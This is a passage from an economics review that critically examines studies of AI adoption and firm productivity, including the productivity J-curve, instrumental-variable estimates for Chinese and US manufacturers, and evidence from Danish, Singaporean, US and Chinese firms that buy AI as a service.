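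Zeng and colleagues argue that the interaction between AI and readiness is less exposed to reverse causation than an ordinary estimate. If successful firms bought more AI, the coefficient on the index would rise in every field. A bias would create a false interaction only if it were stronger where AI and readiness are both high.

Such a bias could arise in medicine, for example. Large firms have far more AI-classed assets than small ones, and they may also gain more when demand in their field rises. AI patents grew especially fast in medicine, and the period includes the pandemic, when demand for many medical products rose. A large medical manufacturer would then have many AI assets, rising readiness and rising revenue per employee, even if its AI had no effect. The regression controls for size, but it uses the same size effect for every field and has no separate year constants for each industry.

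In these firms, as in the US data on AI hiring in the 2010s, AI is more clearly related to new products than to productivity. Zeng and colleagues repeated the regression with the number of trademarks a firm applied for the following year as the outcome. At full readiness, one more unit of the index goes with about 28% more trademark applications.

### Early against late adopters

The sums at full readiness are positive for one large group, which Zeng and colleagues call late adopters. They classed a firm as an early adopter if it advertised for AI staff in 2016 or 2017, around the time Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and as a late adopter otherwise.

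| | Early adopters | Late adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, revenue per employee (standard error) | 0.0125 (0.0494) | 0.1059 (0.0339) |
| Effect at full readiness, revenue per employee | −0.0173 | +0.0269 |
| Interaction, TFP (standard error) | 0.0028 (0.0488) | 0.0741 (0.0301) |
| Effect at full readiness, TFP | −0.0227 | +0.0102 |
| Observations | 3,750 | 12,667 |

Among late adopters, more AI is associated with higher revenue per employee only when readiness is at least 0.75, and with higher TFP only when it is at least 0.86. At a readiness of 0.48, the average for the whole sample, more AI is associated with a loss of almost 3% on both measures.

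Zeng and colleagues conclude that firms that adopted AI before their fields were ready missed the benefits of readiness, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The interaction estimates for revenue per employee differ by 0.093, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, and the ratio for TFP is about 1.2. The early group is small, so its estimates are very imprecise, and a real benefit could have gone undetected.

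The late group also includes firms that never advertised an AI job, where the index can change only through AI assets and mentions in annual reports. Some of the gain attributed to late AI adoption may therefore come from buying servers and software in fields that were modernising.

Firm fixed effects also make it hard to measure AI's effect on early adopters, because they absorb any lasting benefit of an AI team that a firm built by 2016 and then kept at the same size. Many early adopters probably also worked in fields that were already in the top group for AI patents, where readiness couldn't rise any further. Such firms provide little variation for estimating AI's effect, however large it was.

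A more informative test would group firms by how ready their field was when they first hired AI staff. If readiness is the deciding factor, a firm that started in 2016 in a field that was ready by then should do as well as a similar firm that started in 2020. If early adopters do worse in every field, something else about them is more likely to be the reason, such as the quality of the tools they could buy at the time.

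### The regional-policy instrument

To deal with reverse causation, Zeng and colleagues used an instrumental variable that Wu and Wang had developed for startups. Many local governments in China offered firms cash subsidies or tax reductions for adopting AI. If firms didn't see these offers coming, the offers changed AI investment for reasons unrelated to how well each firm was doing. Zeng and colleagues identified 1,343 AI policies and counted how many were active in each firm's province at the end of the previous year. (Their figures suggest that they then took the logarithm of the count.)

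The policies had little effect on firms' AI. In the first stage, the coefficient on the policy measure is 0.0206 (standard error 0.0088). A one-standard-deviation increase in the policy measure raises the AI index by only 4% of its standard deviation. The coefficient is 2.3 times its standard error, which makes it significant at the 5% level, as marked in the table, although the text describes it as significant at the 1% level.

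Squaring that ratio gives an F-statistic of about 5.5, well below the usual minimum of 10. The table reports a first-stage F-statistic of 27.23, but this probably tests all the variables in the regression together. A separate test for weak instruments gives 8.4 for revenue per employee and 8.1 for TFP. Zeng and colleagues accept these values because they pass a lenient threshold that allows a false positive rate of up to 15% instead of 5%.

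Even these figures are probably too favourable. All firms in a province share the same policies, so mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions provide fewer than 200 separate policy values over six years. Zeng and colleagues' standard errors allow for repeated observations of the same firm but treat firms in the same province as independent. If a province's firms do well or badly together for reasons other than these policies, the true standard errors are larger.

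The instrumented estimates are also implausibly large:

| Outcome | Index | Interaction | Interaction in the ordinary regression | Effect at full readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | −1.1668 | 1.0436 | 0.0822 | −0.1232 |
| TFP | −1.1839 | 1.1070 | 0.0480 | −0.0769 |

At average readiness, the first row implies that a firm whose AI index rises by one standard deviation loses about a third of its revenue per employee within a year. A few more AI job adverts and servers seem unlikely to cause such a large loss. A weak instrument that also affects productivity in other ways explains the larger interactions better than Zeng and colleagues' view that readiness matters even more than their ordinary regressions suggest. Even taken literally, the estimates imply that AI lowers revenue per employee by 12% and TFP by 7% at full readiness.

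The policies could easily affect productivity in other ways. A province that promotes AI probably also pays for data centres, research parks and engineering courses, which would most help firms in technically advanced fields. These firms tend to have high readiness, so the policies could create the interaction even if the firms' own AI did not change. A cash subsidy can also free up money for ordinary machinery.

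Zeng and colleagues checked whether the policies work only through AI by looking at firms with no AI hiring and no AI assets, where the policies should then have no effect. For revenue per employee, the interaction between policy and readiness was close to zero at these firms (−0.0040), compared with 0.0376 at the others. For TFP, the figures were 0.0092 and 0.0381, but the difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, so the TFP result is inconclusive.

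It is also unclear which firms the check covers. It uses 4,029 yearly observations reported as having no AI assets, about a quarter of the total, but the summary statistics imply that at most about 3% of observations can have none. Most likely, the group consists of firms that didn't advertise AI jobs, whatever equipment they owned. If so, the check suggests that AI policies were associated with higher productivity only at firms that were hiring AI specialists. That would be only weak evidence in favour of hiring over assets, because firms that hire specialists differ from others in many other ways.

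In the abstract of a later conference version, *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Embeddedness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) do not mention the instrument, but they still attribute the greater benefits of AI in ready fields to outside advances rather than to firms' own changes of direction.

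## Why gains may come years after the investment

A firm that starts using AI may become less productive for several years before it gains anything. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of the firm's productivity dips and then rises above its starting point. During the dip, the firm may really produce less because reorganising disrupts production. Or its productivity may only seem to fall, because staff are building something valuable that the accounts leave out.

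### The same dip from two causes

Suppose a manufacturer has 100 employees who each make $100,000 of goods a year. It moves ten of them off production to build a system that forecasts demand, which lets the others make more of what sells. By year 4, the system needs only two people to maintain it.

| Year | Employees working on the system | Extra goods due to the system | Total goods | Change from year 0 |
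|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | $10.0m | – |
| 1 | 10 | $0.0m | $9.0m | −10% |
| 2 | 10 | $0.4m | $9.4m | −6% |
| 3 | 6 | $0.6m | $10.0m | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | $0.8m | $10.6m | +6% |
| 5 | 2 | $0.8m | $10.6m | +6% |
| 6 | 2 | $0.8m | $10.6m | +6% |

The firm's staff produced as much as ever in year 1, but a tenth of their output was the forecasting system. The accounts include only the goods, so measured productivity falls by a tenth in year 1 and ends up 6% above where it started. The later gain comes from using an asset that the firm had already paid for. In year 2, for example, the firm makes $9.4m of goods and $1m of system, and the system contributes $0.4m. Adding the $1m and subtracting the $0.4m gives $10m, the same as in every other year, so true TFP never changed.

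If the ten employees instead spent their time dealing with stoppages caused by the new system, the table would look the same, but the lost output in year 1 would be a real loss because their work would create no asset. Productivity figures alone can't distinguish between the two cases.

### The algebra of hidden assets

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how large the measurement error is. Hidden investment, such as the work on the forecasting system, is missing from measured output. Hidden capital, the system itself, is missing from the measured inputs. The two omissions pull in opposite directions:

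measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (hidden capital's share of output × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

Since nobody observes hidden assets directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from investment that the accounts do record, such as computers. The formula then becomes

measured − true = (m − 1) × s × (g_K − g_I)

Here, s is recorded investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. The multiplier m is the total value firms create for each recorded dollar. If a $1 computer comes with $3 of training and redesigned routines, m is 4.

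Suppose firms spend 2% of output on such equipment, and m is 4. Early on, investment grows by 40% a year and the stock by 20%, so the error in measured TFP growth is 3 × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.40), which makes measured growth 1.2 percentage points too low. Later, investment grows by only 5% and the stock by 15%, so measured growth is 0.6 points too high. Once both grow at the same rate, the error in growth disappears, even if firms still make large uncounted investments.

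Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the multiplier from stock market values, treating any amount by which a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets as hidden assets. They put the multiplier at about 2 to 3 for research and development, and cite an earlier estimate of about 12 for computers. But share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so a boom in AI shares would look like a boom in hidden assets even if firms had built none.

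In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that counting the hidden assets linked to computers and software raises US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The 2018 version found almost no correction for research and development, where investment had grown steadily for decades, and found that AI spending had only just become large enough to matter. The correction made the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 larger instead of explaining it, because firms had been building hidden assets quickly before 2004 as well.

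In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. Correcting for software raised estimated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, but the corrections for France, Germany, Britain and Japan were far smaller. Where a country's figures implied that an asset was worth less than it had cost, they treated the result as an anomaly and used the estimate for all five countries together instead. Their calculation therefore assumes that firms did not waste money on software.

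The stock market method also can't separate hidden assets from disruption, because the multiplier includes both. If a firm must go through a year of stoppages to get a working system, the stoppages are part of the system's cost. Separating the two requires evidence from inside the firm.

### The first loss at US manufacturers

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for that evidence in confidential Census Bureau data from before ChatGPT's release. In a 2021 survey of about 28,500 factories, managers reported where they used AI, for example in quality control, maintenance or sales forecasting. About 23% of US factories used AI. The researchers also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms, using a narrower measure of AI use in 2017.

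They combined each factory's answers into an AI index. The table shows the difference in productivity associated with an index one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Coefficient (standard error) | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, ordinary regression, TFP | −0.013 (0.007) | −1.3% |
| Factories in 2021, instrumental variable, TFP | −0.587 (0.230) | −44% |
| Firms, 2012–2017, firm fixed effects, value added for given inputs | −0.019 (0.005) | −1.9% |

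The ordinary regression shows a clear loss only when it controls for the capital stock. Without that control, the difference is −0.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Factories with more AI therefore produced about as much per worker as similar factories, but used more equipment.

The fixed-effects estimate, which assumes that hardly any firm used AI in 2012, is the most precise of the three, but it doesn't rule out that firms adopted AI because their business was getting worse.

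McElheran and colleagues checked whether earlier productivity predicted AI use. Factories with more AI in 2021 had not grown faster since 2019, and their labour productivity in 2019 was, if anything, slightly lower. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded in a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, that prior productivity does not predict use. They find this reassuring because economists usually worry that successful firms adopt more AI, but the greater danger for a study that reports a loss is that struggling firms adopt more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* also raises the possibility that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff find AI more attractive.

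### The case for causation, and the 44%

The instrument is based on a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% of factories named a lack of AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues argue that the other factories found AI easier to adopt for reasons unrelated to how well they made things, since few managers had been hired for their knowledge of AI. The researchers also controlled for management practices and the share of staff with degrees.

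Factories that did not name expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labour productivity was about 6% lower. Dividing by that small difference in the AI index turns a TFP difference of about 5% into the 44% loss, and magnifies any flaw in the instrument about twelvefold.

This comparison is probably flawed. The shares of factories naming each barrier add up to almost 100%, which suggests that each manager gave only one answer. If so, the factories that supposedly had enough expertise are mostly ones whose managers named cost (43% of all factories) or saw no use for AI (28%). A manager who names expertise has presumably found a use for AI and thinks the factory can afford it, and such factories may be better run. The others would then be less productive even if AI had no effect.

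McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument on workshops that make small custom orders and on firms with a single factory, two groups where it did not predict AI use. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI, it should have no link with productivity in these groups. They found differences of only −2% and −1%, but with standard errors of about 3 points, neither result excludes the 6% found in the full sample, so the test is weak.

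McElheran and colleagues also tried using a different answer to the same question as their instrument: that AI was already widely used at the factory. This answer predicted AI use much more strongly, and the estimates based on it showed no loss in productivity. The researchers attribute this to managers who adopt AI because they expect to gain from it.

The 44% loss applies to the roughly 3% of factories whose AI use depended on having the expertise, and *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* does not present it as typical. These factories were much less likely than average to keep their information in digital form, so their AI may have had poor data to learn from. A loss of 1% to 2% is much better supported. The first 2025 version of the paper claimed "causal evidence" of J-curve-shaped returns in its abstract. The December version drops that phrase from the abstract and describes the instrument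 as one part of a wider body of evidence.

### Half-finished goods, robots and job cuts

McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses were real, not just a matter of accounting. Their best evidence is work-in-progress inventory, the goods a factory has started but not finished. If a new camera system wrongly rejects good parts, for example, the parts pile up while someone inspects them by hand, and the next machine has to wait. Inventory would not pile up this way if staff were only spending time building an asset that the accounts leave out.

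In the instrumental-variable estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI adds $2.9 million to the yearly change in this inventory, compared with an average change of about $0.4 million. The same increase raises the number of industrial robots by about 50% and cuts employment by about 43%. The increase in robots suggests that factories had to rebuild their production lines around AI. The job cuts are hard to square with the idea that productivity dipped because staff were busy building assets, unless the factories dismissed some people and reassigned others.

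All three results rely on the same doubtful instrument, and no ordinary use of AI would eliminate two jobs in five, so the direction of each result is more believable than its size.

### Why older factories lose more

Older firms lost more. In the 2012–2017 panel, the effect of one standard deviation more AI is

effect = 0.079 − 0.031 × ln(age of the firm)

A five-year-old firm gained about 3%, a 25-year-old firm lost 2% and a 50-year-old firm lost 4%. The effect changes from a gain to a loss when a firm is about 13 years old. The loss was also smaller at firms that wanted to grow through new products and markets, perhaps because they could spread the cost of the system over more sales.

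One reason may be that old factories have more to lose, because their routines draw on years of experience. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant where workers wrote production problems on whiteboards, and engineers used the notes to fix faults along the whole line. If managers drop this routine because a machine now monitors the line, the factory loses the workers' observations.

The survey supports this. In the estimates that use the instrument, greater use of AI led factories over 25 years old to give up structured management practices, especially having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this explains about half of the TFP loss at old factories, because worse management alone produces a 32% loss and the overall loss is 68%. But percentage losses this large can't be added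 together. Logarithms can, and measured that way management accounts for about a third of the loss.

A loss at one factory may also overstate the loss to the firm as a whole. According to another instrumental-variable estimate, factories had about 40% higher labour productivity when other factories in the same firm used more AI. That figure is again hard to believe, but a firm could plausibly test a system at one site and avoid repeating the mistakes at its other sites.

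### Growth after 2017, among the survivors

The upward part of the curve comes from following the firms from 2017 to 2021. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years:

| Outcome, 2017–2021 | Extra growth | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.84% | 0.23 |
| Revenue | 0.47% | 0.18 |
| Revenue per employee | 0.34% | 0.16 |

Over 2012–2017, the same difference in AI was associated with 2.6% lower sales, and the extra revenue after 2017 recovers less than a fifth of that loss. On these figures, the average firm had begun to recover by 2021 but was still well below its starting point, so the data show the bottom of a J-curve but not yet a rise above the original level.

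McElheran and colleagues also report about 2% faster productivity growth among younger businesses. In their regression, that figure applies to a firm that has just opened, and the estimate for a ten-year-old firm is 0.8%.

The later estimates include only firms that were still in the data in 2021, which could show a gain where there is none. Suppose there are 100 firms with AI and 100 without, all the same size. Twelve of the AI firms close and the rest grow by 4%, while eight of the other firms close and the rest grow by 2%. The surviving AI firms grow by 2 percentage points more than the other survivors, but when closures are counted, the AI group shrinks by 8.5% and the other group by 6.2%.

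The gain in employment would vanish if firms with more AI had a closure rate just one percentage point higher and the firms that closed were of average size. McElheran and colleagues don't report closure rates by AI use. They could easily include closures in their employment and revenue results, since their growth formula works for a firm that falls to zero. They acknowledge that the later results probably still have some upward bias. The initial loss may be biased too, because that comparison would leave out any firm that AI ruined before 2017.

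A temporary slump would also produce a J-curve. Suppose firms bought AI in 2016 because orders were falling, and orders recovered in 2018. Their productivity would drop and then rise even if the AI had no effect. Controlling for each firm's productivity in 2017, as McElheran and colleagues do, removes only part of this distortion.

### What would count against the J-curve

A theory that allows for early losses, then no effect, and eventually gains can fit almost any single result. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found no consistent advantage in revenue per employee for heavy users of AI. It suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, but the figures would look the same if no gains were coming. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming delayed gains whenever early performance is weak.

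Testing this theory requires a specific time frame for the gains. If they arrive within about five years, the firms that adopted AI first should be more productive than other firms by then. US firms that hired AI specialists in 2010–2014 had no clear productivity gain by 2018, and neither did early adopters in China by 2022. Both results are evidence against a short J-curve, but not against one that lasts ten years.

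In the hidden-asset version, staff are building something valuable that investors should notice, so a firm's market value should hold up or rise while its measured productivity dips. If both fall, the firm is probably doing badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar test for the technology as a whole. If investment in it creates no substantial hidden assets, it is not a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes production across the economy.

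Under their formula, measured growth exceeds true growth only after hidden investment starts growing more slowly than the capital stock. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that the US is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Faster national productivity growth does not establish this by itself. If hidden investment in AI is still growing faster than the capital stock, the formula implies that measured growth is too low and that the acceleration must have another cause.

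If disruption is the explanation, stocks of half-finished goods should shrink again as productivity recovers. McElheran and colleagues estimated the effect on inventory only for 2021, so a later survey of the same factories would be a good test of this.

### One, three or six years

Compared with year 0, productivity at the manufacturer with the forecasting system is down 10% after one year, unchanged after three and up 6% after six. Economists with the same data could correctly report a loss, no effect or a gain, depending on which year they compare with year 0.

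The starting year affects the measured gain as much as the lag does. An economist whose data run from year 1 to year 4 would find that productivity rose by 18%, although it ended only 6% above its original level. The same effect could inflate the measured gains of US firms from 2018 to 2024 if many of them began the period in a dip.

Studies that simply compare users with non-users mix firms at different stages. Suppose 50 firms like this one adopted AI a year ago, 30 adopted three years ago and 20 adopted six years ago. Their average change is

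0.5 × (−10%) + 0.3 × 0% + 0.2 × 6% = −3.8%

When a technology is spreading quickly, most users are recent ones, so the average can stay negative even if every firm eventually gains.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) models each firm's gain as the long-run gain multiplied by a function that rises from zero to one in the years after adoption. This suits a system whose benefits build up gradually. But because the function never goes below zero, the model can't represent an initial loss at a firm with a positive long-run gain. Fitting it to the manufacturer would therefore misstate both the timing and the size of the gain.

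The safest approach is to measure from a year before adoption and estimate a separate effect for each year afterwards, as the Irish study did. That requires adoption dates, which McElheran and colleagues lack. Some of their firms may have used AI for four years by 2017 and others for a few months. Their data therefore provide some evidence that losses come before growth, but can't be used to estimate how many years a firm should expect to wait.

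## Firms that buy AI as a service

The factories in the Census Bureau survey adopted AI before ChatGPT's release. Most businesses can now subscribe to a chatbot or use AI features in software they already have. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of planned AI spending for 2026 at firms with fewer than 500 employees, and 54% at larger ones. The median smaller firm planned to spend only $12,500 on AI that year.

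Firms that buy AI as a service may use it every day without employing an AI specialist, so newer studies measure AI use in other ways. They have found faster sales growth at some small firms that use AI and slower hiring at others, but no clear gain yet in revenue per employee or TFP.

### Counting use instead of specialists

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm with five employees can use AI to write its product listings without advertising an AI job or filing a patent. A study that measures AI use by counting AI specialists misses these firms, and the more such firms benefit from AI, the more the study will understate AI's effect.

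The simplest alternative is to ask firms whether they use AI, as Denmark's statistical office has done since 2022. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code. The answers look fairly reliable. Firms that report AI use in one year usually report it in the next, and about half of the firms using AI said it had not yet been profitable, which they would be unlikely to say if they were trying to impress.

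Payments are harder to misreport. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026), by three researchers at JPMorganChase's research arm, the JPMorganChase Institute, used transactions in Chase business accounts to identify firms that pay for AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*, reports that the share of small businesses paying for AI rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. Of the firms founded in 2025, 6.5% paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019.

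Payment records show the month a firm started paying for AI, but they miss free tools and AI features included in other software. According to Chase (2026), more small businesses say they use AI than pay for it, and most of those that paid in July 2026 spent no more than $50 that month, so a paying firm may still use AI very little.

For listed companies, researchers can also use what managers tell investors. These statements cover many countries and go back many years, but they are as selective as annual reports.

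### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, followed 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. They ran a keyword search on transcripts of about 340,000 earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model to classify whether each passage from the search showed that the company was already using AI or investing in it. The freight company XPO's announcement that it had deployed AI models to improve its freight flows counted, but a remark that AI is on everyone's mind did not. The model's classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences.

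A company counts as an adopter once two calls in a row contain such a passage. Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters to companies that never became adopters but were in the same sector and had similar size, margins, debt and recent growth. They used an estimator that avoids comparing late adopters with early ones.

Over the whole period, revenue per employee grew at about the same rate among adopters and the matched companies. The results change when Rice and Guerrini split the data at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows how much faster or slower adopters grew than the matched companies, on average, over roughly the first three years after adoption.

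| Difference in yearly growth, percentage points | Before late 2022 (standard error) | From late 2022 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) |
| Employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) |

The later gain in revenue per employee is 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a change between the two periods is stronger, because that change is about 2.8 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

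About half of the later gain comes from slower growth in employment. The first two rows imply a gain of 0.73 + 0.69 = 1.42 points, close to the direct estimate. Of the three later estimates, only the one for employment is statistically significant at the 5% level. Adopters probably hired more slowly than similar companies after 2022, but it is uncertain whether they sold more.

Rice and Guerrini interpret the later results as a sign that generative AI is starting to replace labour and that the upswing of the J-curve may have begun. They note that companies now use AI differently. In 2015, about 80% of the companies that discussed their own AI discussed only products for customers. By the end of 2025, about 20% discussed only internal uses, such as tools for their own staff, and 46% discussed both.

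But the two periods also cover different adopters. The later data include no quarters from before a 2020 adopter began using AI, so the later estimate must come largely from companies that adopted after ChatGPT's release. The estimate doesn't show that the early adopters recovered from their losses, as the J-curve would require. The later adopters may have done better because they had better tools, or because they were already different companies.

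Some companies may also talk about AI because they are cutting costs. A manager who has frozen hiring has a good reason to tell investors that AI will do the work. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that their matching can't remove the effect of restructuring plans that coincide with talk of AI. In a simpler regression for the whole period, employment growth was 1.4 points lower at adopters than at the matched companies. The gap widened to 2.7 points when Rice and Guerrini kept only passages the model had classified with at least 90% confidence. They think the gap widened because fewer companies were misclassified, but companies that are restructuring may also describe their AI plans in more definite terms.

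### Revenue per employee when hiring slows

Bonin and colleagues measured hiring more precisely by linking the AI survey to a register of every wage payment in Denmark. For each firm that first reported using AI in 2023, they extended its 2021–2022 employment trend and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11% below trend, relative to firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

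Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees accounted for the whole gap and were about 15% below trend. These firms hired fewer people but did not lose more of their existing staff. Wages did not change. Larger adopters stayed on trend, although they too shifted away from the occupations most exposed to AI.

A fall of this size can greatly increase revenue per employee. Suppose a small firm's trend would have taken it to 60 employees and €12 million of revenue, or €200,000 per employee, but it has only 51 employees. Its revenue per employee then depends on how well its sales held up:

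| Revenue | Revenue compared with trend | Revenue per employee | Revenue per employee compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| €12.0m | 0% | €235,000 | +18% |
| €11.4m | −5% | €224,000 | +12% |
| €10.8m | −10% | €212,000 | +6% |
| €10.2m | −15% | €200,000 | 0% |

When revenue is 5% or 10% below trend, the firm sells less than it otherwise would have, but its revenue per employee is higher. The wage records don't include revenue, so they can't show which row best describes Danish firms.

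If sales stayed on trend because a subscription costing a few hundred euros a month did the work of nine people, the productivity gain would be real, and TFP would rise too. In ordinary outsourcing, the contractor's bill offsets much of the saving in wages, but an AI subscription may cost very little. If instead the firm stopped hiring because orders were weak, and tried AI to save money, its sales would have fallen as well, and AI might have contributed nothing.

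At firms that adopted AI, employment fell about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations, which suggests that AI played some part in the decline. But Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it, because a firm's wider strategy may determine both its use of AI and its hiring.

The trends are another weakness, because many firms were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022. A firm that grew by 5% a year then and stopped growing afterwards would be about 14% below trend three years later, even if it never used AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes this distortion only if growth slowed by as much in both groups. Both groups followed their trends closely before 2023, but Bonin and colleagues had fitted the trends to those same years, so the close fit is weak evidence that the trends would have continued.

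Most studies of AI adoption use annual accounts, which may be too imprecise to detect such changes. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the plausible effects on employment ranged from about −8% to +5%, so they couldn't have told from those data alone whether adopters had grown or shrunk.

### Sales growth without a clear productivity gain

*Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance* (Liu, 2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, uses job adverts from 2018 to 2024 to study firms in Singapore. In the year firms posted their first AI job advert, they had about 4% more employees and about 8% more revenue than similar firms without AI adverts. A year later, they had about 7% more employees and about 16% more revenue. After that, neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

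The opposite results for employment in Denmark and Singapore may come from how each study measures AI. The Singapore study uses job adverts, which Liu notes are likely to miss firms that use off-the-shelf tools or outside suppliers. Firms that advertise jobs are also trying to hire, so they were probably more likely than others to be growing anyway. The Danish survey counts any firm that uses AI, even if it is not hiring.

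Liu found no statistically significant gain in value added per worker within four years of the first AI advert, and suggests that firms may first have to reorganise, as in the J-curve. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that productivity stayed the same. Even the four-year estimate of 0.47, which would normally mean a gain of about 60%, is not significant.

Part of the imprecision probably comes from the formula. Liu calculates value added as profit plus wages, which is negative when a firm's losses exceed its wage bill. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so Liu uses the inverse hyperbolic sine:

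asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

For large positive values, this function changes almost as a logarithm does. But if Liu measured value added in dollars, the function would fall from about 11.5 to −11.5 for a firm whose value added per worker went from $50,000 to −$50,000. If one adopter in a hundred had such a swing, the average among adopters would fall by 0.23, as much as if productivity had dropped by about 20% at every adopter.

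The same sensitivity may explain the one significant gain among the sectors Liu examined. In information and communications, AI use was associated with an increase of 0.71 in log value added per worker, which would mean a doubling.

US payment data also show growth in sales. *Scaling up* (Lichtenberg, JPMorganChase Institute, 2026) uses transactions from about 124,000 small businesses to compare firms that paid for AI regularly with firms that had only tried it. It reports that regular users took in about $47,000 more revenue in their first year, around 4% of the $1.2 million the average one had made the year before. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and the Institute concludes that profit margins were largely unchanged.

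Taken literally, these figures imply an extra $16,000 of profit, which would raise a margin of 10% to 10.9%. But revenue and profit can grow without productivity growing. The extra $47,000 of revenue might have required another part-time employee, or many more hours from the owner, who often draws no wage. The published results don't include headcounts or hours, so they can't show whether the firms produced more per worker.

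Only younger firms had clear gains. In months 13 to 18 of regular use, firms up to three years old had 6.1% higher revenue than the comparison group, and firms aged four to seven had 7.3% higher revenue. Firms at least eight years old had no statistically significant gain at any point. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that older firms may have established processes that make AI harder to integrate, but that this can't be tested with the data. This resembles the pattern among US manufacturers, where older firms lost more productivity after adopting AI.

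Comparing regular users with firms that tried AI is better than comparing them with all other firms, because both groups were interested enough to pay. But whether a firm keeps paying depends partly on how well it is doing. A café that loses customers may cancel its AI subscription along with other expenses, while a busy one keeps it. The busy café would then have higher revenue and more months of AI use, even if AI had helped neither. This bias could be largest for young firms, because their fortunes tend to change faster.

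Barwick and colleagues found the largest effect, at a leading e-commerce platform in China that built generative AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. One part of the system, launched in April 2024, writes product listings and edits images and videos. Another, launched that July, suggests products and suppliers, prepares daily performance reports and helps with customer service. After a free month, a seller pays 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

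The platform recorded every seller's AI use and monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025. Barwick and colleagues matched adopters to similar sellers and focused on those with annual sales below 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. Adopting AI raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly because the number of orders rose by 47.0%. The average order value therefore rose by only about 3%. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains, and instrumental-variable estimates were similar.

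A gain of this size is more plausible for a tiny shop than for a large company. A seller with ten orders a week needs only five more to grow by half, and better photographs and descriptions might achieve that. But a seller may start using AI in the same month that it decides to expand, buys advertising and adds products, and matching sellers on earlier sales doesn't control for that decision. The result also depends on a platform that supplies its own data and ready-made tools, so it may not apply to a shop that buys an ordinary chatbot. Barwick and colleagues cite a study in which an AI business assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well but harmed those who were doing badly, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

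Adopters also spent less staff time per order, which is the closest these data come to a measure of labour productivity. Some of that reduction would have happened even if AI saved no labour, because writing a listing takes the same time whether the product sells ten times or fifteen. If total staff time stayed the same, 47% more orders would cut the time per order by 32%. Output per hour would still rise, but because firms sold more, not because they did each task faster. Barwick and colleagues also found that adopters produced more product content and changed their listings more often, so AI probably did speed up some of the work.

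In product categories where customers had found it hard to judge what they were buying, existing sellers' total sales rose, and more sellers and new products appeared. The extra sales therefore did not come only from other sellers on the platform, and Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded these markets. Some of the additional customers may still have come from other platforms or ordinary shops, whose losses would not appear in the platform's records.

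### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Light use could explain much of this. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week and gets twice as much done in 1.5 of them produces less than 4% more. If the firm's other employees use AI as little, the effect would be hard to notice in its accounts.

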